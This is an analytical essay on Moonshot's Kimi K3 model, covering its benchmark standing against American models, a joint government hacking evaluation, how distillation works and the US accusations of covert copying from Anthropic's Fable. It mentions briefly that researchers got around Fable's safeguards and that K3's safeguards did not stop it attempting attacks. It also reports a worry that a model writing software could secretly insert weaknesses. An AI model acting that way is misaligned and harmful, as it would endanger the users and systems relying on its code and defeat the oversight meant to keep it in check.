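People had already called two Moonshot models "another DeepSeek moment" in 2025, Kimi K2 in July and K2 Thinking in November. Moonshot reported that K2 Thinking scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 41.7% for GPT-5. According to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate*, CNBC reported that the model cost only $4.6 million to train, and Moonshot did not comment on the figure. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, asked whether to expect such a moment every couple of months. CAISI later found that K2 Thinking was far behind GPT-5 at hacking.

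Investors took little notice of either model. RADII's *Beijing-Based Moonshot AI Just Left DeepSeek in the Dust With New Launch* argued that the muted reaction to K2 Thinking was itself the news, because strong, inexpensive Chinese models had become routine.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, listed ten possible "DeepSeek moments" between R1 and K3. They include both Kimi models, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and one American release, GPT-5, which alarmed people because it was less impressive than they had hoped. Ten in 18 months is about one every eight weeks, close to the rate Wolf had suggested. thezvi complained that the reaction always followed the same steps: a Chinese company releases a model, someone cites one impressive test, and commentators announce that America's lead has gone. Events this frequent cannot be very surprising, but K3 had a better claim to the label than most of the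 others because it came closer to the frontier.

### The week after the release

Axios declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", citing Arena's two rankings. Further down, it mentioned that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing newer models that might restore some of the lead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who calls the race to AGI a dangerous fiction, answered the headline "China just erased America's AI lead" with "No it didn't", though he thought K3 impressive. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who had an interest in people taking his ranking seriously, told Fortune (2026) that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year".

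In a more considered report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models were six to eight months behind. He said the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks", which was correct if K3 matched Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier. He was less certain when he spoke to Chow (2026) for *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had just announced a strong model of its own.

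Several well-known technology commentators also revived the Sputnik comparison, calling K3 an "AI Sputnik moment" in online posts tracked by the research firm GlobalData, according to Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026). GlobalData noted that it was measuring anxiety as much as the model's capabilities.

Shares fell, but it is hard to conclude from the pattern that investors had lost confidence in American AI. On Friday 17 July the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC lost 7% and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9%. By early afternoon in New York, Nvidia was down 1.2%, compared with 17% in the panic over R1. Investors had already been selling chip shares before K3 came out. The steepest fall Gordon reports was in a Chinese company, Z.ai, which lost almost 30% in Hong Kong because a domestic rival had overtaken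 it. Investors seem to have worried at least as much about which companies could still charge for models as about which country made the best ones.

David Sacks used K3 to argue against regulating AI, as he had used R1, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). This time he could also point to government restrictions on American models. In June the government had briefly imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards, and it had asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Such measures can make a rival look closer by keeping the best American models out of public rankings, even though the rival's model has not improved.

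K3 was about on time by the longer record, though early compared with Elon Musk's suggestion that China might approach the best American models in the first quarter of 2027. thezvi notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, saying that K3 was roughly where he would have expected. The forecasts were about matching models like Fable 5, so K3 looked like a bigger shock to people who assumed it had matched them.

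### Strong on some tests and weak on others

On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, published the results of their joint security test of K3. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most capable American models finished it six and seven times. In a public test of exploiting known flaws in a web browser's code, K3 scored 32%, and the leading American models averaged 76%. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at this work.

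The institutes called their results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single test. They switched off the American models' safety filters, which the public cannot do, to measure the models' full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The simulated network was small and had no one defending it, so success there does not mean K3 could break into a well-run company.

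In the same month, K3 was first, third or far behind, depending on the test. scaling01 worked out how many months behind K3 was on several measures. The last line below is the judgement of Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. Froman (2026) interviewed him in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* the week Moonshot published the weights.

| Measure | How far K3 trailed |
|---|---|
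| Artificial Analysis's index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index, trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index (preliminary score), nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | More than 7 months |
| Hacking, in the joint test | About 6 months |

Part of the explanation is what the tests cover. Moonshot published results for 35 tests. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and that none covered hacking, biology or very long documents. Artificial Analysis gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's best subjects, while Epoch AI's index includes hard mathematics.

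The test conditions also helped K3 a little. Moonshot ran it at maximum effort throughout. Fable 5's safety filters redirect some requests to a weaker model, which happened on 35% of the tasks in one of the programming tests. Moonshot disclosed this in a footnote and said it might have lowered Fable's score.

Developers can also prepare for public tests without cheating. If customers look at a certain kind of programming score, a company can train its model on thousands of similar problems during reinforcement learning. The model does improve at those problems, but it may improve much less at anything else. Voters in Arena's front-end test judge a web page largely by how it looks and works, so they are unlikely to notice whether its code is secure.

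Small weaknesses also add up over the 32 steps of the simulated attack. If all the steps were equally hard, a model that finished one attempt in ten would be getting each step right about 93% of the time, since 0.93³² is about 0.1. A model that finished two attempts in three would need about 98.7%, less than six points more.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers another explanation. If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Claude, K3 would have inherited Claude's strengths in programming and office work but very little of its skill at advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks hacking requests. This fits the hacking results but doesn't explain why K3 was also weak at research mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block, so at least some of K3's unevenness must have another cause.

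### How one model learns from another

The main argument about K3 became whether Moonshot had copied, and how much it had gained by doing so. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Suppose a strong model, the teacher, gives "therefore" a 70% chance of coming next, "so" 25% and "but" 5%. The teacher's owner can see all three numbers and train a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. American companies routinely do this to make cheaper versions of their own models.

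An outsider who pays for access normally sees only the word that the teacher chose. The outsider can still train on the finished text:

1. Write or collect a large number of questions, chosen to draw out the abilities the student lacks.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, including any working it shows.
3. Throw away the bad answers. In mathematics and programming a program can check them.
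4. Train the student to predict each answer token by token. If the student gave the teacher's word a probability *p*, its error for that word is −ln *p*. A word it rated at 10% gives an error of 2.3, and one it rated at 90% an error of 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

scaling01 mentions a looser method, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher marks them. This extends R1's kind of reinforcement learning to subjects such as essay writing, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. It also leaves less trace in the student's style, because the student never imitates the teacher's wording.

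Training the student takes less work because the teacher's answers already reflect the results of expensive research. Anthropic may have tried many ways of teaching Claude to repair a large program. A rival that trains on Claude's repairs doesn't have to find out which ways failed.

### What Anthropic and the White House alleged

The best-known numbers on distillation are older than K3. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says this broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on users in China. Anthropic does not object to all distillation. Tom's Hardware quotes it as saying that the technique can be legitimate when a company applies it to its own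 models.

The three companies' 16 million exchanges would be too few to build a model from nothing, even combined, but they could have supplied a great deal of the post-training. The examples DeepSeek used to train R1 averaged 1,400 tokens for general subjects and 6,100 for mathematics. If each exchange produced a number of tokens in that range, the total would be 22 to 98 billion, at most 0.3% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4. But R1's largest stage of post-training on examples used only about 800,000 of them, one-twentieth of 16 million.

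On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a new accusation, writing that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for the purpose and switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection (CyberScoop, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, probably for training. He published no evidence and did not say how many exchanges or accounts were involved. The 16 million exchanges often quoted in connection with K3 took place before Fable came out, and Anthropic attributed them to three companies.

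Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist. Sarah Heck, a policy executive at Anthropic, wrote that Chinese theft of American models created serious risks to national security. Anthropic had earlier admitted that it could not say precisely how much the copiers had gained. Klein, an Anthropic employee, told Fox News in February that the gain was "meaningful" and "substantial".

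### The replies

Moonshot did not answer Reuters at first, but one of its employees, Randy Xia, joked in response that because Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, Moonshot must have researched, distilled, trained and released a frontier model in 15 days, which deserved a Guinness world record. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported the exchange.

The dates are wrong, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3, although Washington interrupted some foreigners' access to it that month. Even 37 days is too short to develop the whole model, and K3's knowledge reportedly stops in early 2026, so Moonshot must have gathered most of its training text before Fable was available. But several weeks is long enough to collect Fable's answers and use them in post-training. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using Fable in K3's development, a smaller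 claim than the one Xia mocked.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded". China's commerce ministry accused Washington of a double standard. It said that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies distilled Chinese models themselves (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2026).

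The second point is partly true. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to produce early post-training data for Inkling, a model it released the day before K3, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 agent on the same Kimi model. But Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic forbids competitors to train on Claude. The ministry can fairly say that learning from a foreign model is normal, but not that these companies did what Anthropic complained of.

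Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several outside researchers also criticised the accusation because it came without evidence. McGuire thinks the model itself provides some evidence. K3 often says it is Claude when users ask, and its style resembles Fable's. These are reasons for suspicion, but a model can also pick up Claude's name and style from the many Claude-written texts on the web. DeepSeek gave the same explanation for traces of OpenAI's models in V3.

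### How much did copying contribute?

Most specialists who commented thought copying explained some of K3's performance, but not most of it. thezvi considered distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story", but clearly far from all of it. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, thought its contribution was small at most. Kyle Chan of Brookings wrote that K3 "puts to rest the idea" that Chinese models are good only because they distil American ones. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, agreed that distillation could not explain K3's performance. OpenAI had itself accused DeepSeek of copying, so he had little reason to play down copying by a Chinese rival.

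K3's profile supports a middle view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom thezvi quotes, estimated that the quality of its pretraining (the long first stage, on general text) was about eight months behind the frontier. thezvi thinks its post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. We would expect this difference if Moonshot had done the pretraining itself and had some help with post-training. But Moonshot may also be better at post-training than at pretraining. Nobody outside the company can separate the two explanations without knowing how K3 would have scored without training on Claude's answers.

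An American diplomatic cable claimed in April that models built by covert distillation look comparable to the original on selected tests but do not reproduce its full performance. The gap between K3's public scores and its results in hacking and mathematics is consistent with that claim. The gap could equally have arisen if Moonshot copied nothing and simply focused on the abilities that customers want and public tests measure.

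### Can a copier take the lead?

A model trained only to imitate another will normally end up no better than the original, because it learns the original's mistakes along with its skills. Copying also causes a delay, because Moonshot could not collect Fable's answers until Anthropic let people use Fable, and it then needed time to train on them. If an American company keeps a model to itself for three months and a copier needs another two, the copier is five months behind the best model, though it looks only two months behind in public. Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, lengthens the delay.

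Copying can therefore close a gap, but a company also needs good research of its own to take the lead. Such a company can discard the teacher's wrong answers, train on the right ones and continue with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. In those subjects it may pass the teacher. Interconnects notes that students sometimes outperform their teachers. It also argues that following is cheaper than leading even without copying, because the leader has already shown which directions work. For this reason it thinks K3 should raise estimates of the chance that China will one day lead outright, though it still expects American companies to stay ahead.

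A Chinese lead would mean a model that beat every American one across mathematics, science, programming and security, including on private tests. No developer could achieve that by imitating American models. K3 did not achieve it, but its first place for web pages is a small lead of the same kind. It shows that, in a narrow field where users' taste decides the result, Moonshot can outdo the companies it is accused of copying.

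The dispute also matters for American companies' revenue. McGuire worries that these companies won't be able to justify spending many billions of dollars on a new model if a rival can soon reproduce part of the result almost for free. But he says distillation replaces only part of the training process, and Chinese companies still need American chips for the rest. He doubts that anyone can stop distillation completely, so he would restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power.

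### Sanctions threats and an open letter

The American government wanted to punish Moonshot without discouraging open-weight models, which the White House had promised to support. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes how Kratsios tried to separate the two aims by praising "legitimate AI distillation" as vital to open innovation and condemning only covert distillation. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that a Commerce Department agency opened a formal investigation into whether companies such as Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, but that talks about putting Moonshot on the department's blacklist were only preliminary.

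American companies were also divided. Twenty-five of them, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though Amodei later wrote that it had never called for a ban. Nearly 200 start-ups asked the government not to cut off their access to Chinese models, and China's commerce ministry drew attention to their request.

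McGuire wants Washington to stop American businesses from dealing in Chinese models and American cloud companies from hosting them. He argues that a model that writes much of a company's software could insert weaknesses into it, and that nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights. Interconnects replies that attackers abroad would keep using the Chinese models anyway, while American defenders would be left with models whose safeguards block many security tasks. Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different uses. Washington could restrict which models may write software for cars and routers and still let security teams study Chinese ones.

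The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres, which covers Thailand, would make it harder to do what Kratsios said Moonshot had done. K3 may have added urgency, but officials were worried about such data centres well before July.

### The gap in December 2026

American companies soon released newer models, as Axios had said they might, and K3 fell from third place in July to ninth by mid-September. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Anthropic newer versions of Fable. Chinese companies also kept improving their models. Within days of K3's release, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it claimed was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV. DeepSeek improved V4 in August, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November.

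Recent estimates of the gap are longer than those from July. On 12 November Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that American laboratories led by six to nine months, and that distillation had kept Chinese ones close "for a while". On 27 November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. But in October China Daily had put the gap at about 3%.

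These figures disagree less than they seem to, partly because they describe different dates. A country's lag is shortest on the day it releases a strong model, then grows by a day every day until it releases a better one. K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index when it came out. Wang wrote his essay almost four months later, when the lag would have been 8.3 to 9.2 months if no Chinese company had improved on K3. Some progress since July would bring it down into Wang's range. His estimate therefore does not mean that China has lost ground compared with earlier years. Fedasiuk's "matter of weeks" came when the lag was shortest, and from the tests most favourable to K3.

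Much of the remaining difference between reports comes from their units. On Epoch AI's scale, K3 had a preliminary score of about 155.5 and Fable 5 had 160. That gap is 3% of Fable's score, or about four months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year, so one article can put the two models 3% apart and another can put them four months apart. China Daily may have used a different test, but its percentage, like Stanford's 2.7%, is of little use for judging a race.

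Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a new version in October, so K3's 57 points in July cannot be compared with scores published since. A newer model with a lower score may well be better. K3 fell from third to ninth before the change, because new competitors outscored it.

On this evidence, Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best public American ones in early December, close to the average of seven months since 2023. The lag is probably shorter in everyday programming and office work and longer in mathematics and hacking. K3 narrowed the overall gap for a few weeks. The estimates exclude unreleased models. In July, scaling01 argued that nobody would have said China was catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released the models they were finishing.

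If models improve faster each year, a six-month lag in 2026 means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024, as thezvi points out. McGuire expects the American lead to grow over the next year. scaling01 projects from trend lines that Chinese models will reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a plausible range from the end of December 2026 to the middle of June 2027.
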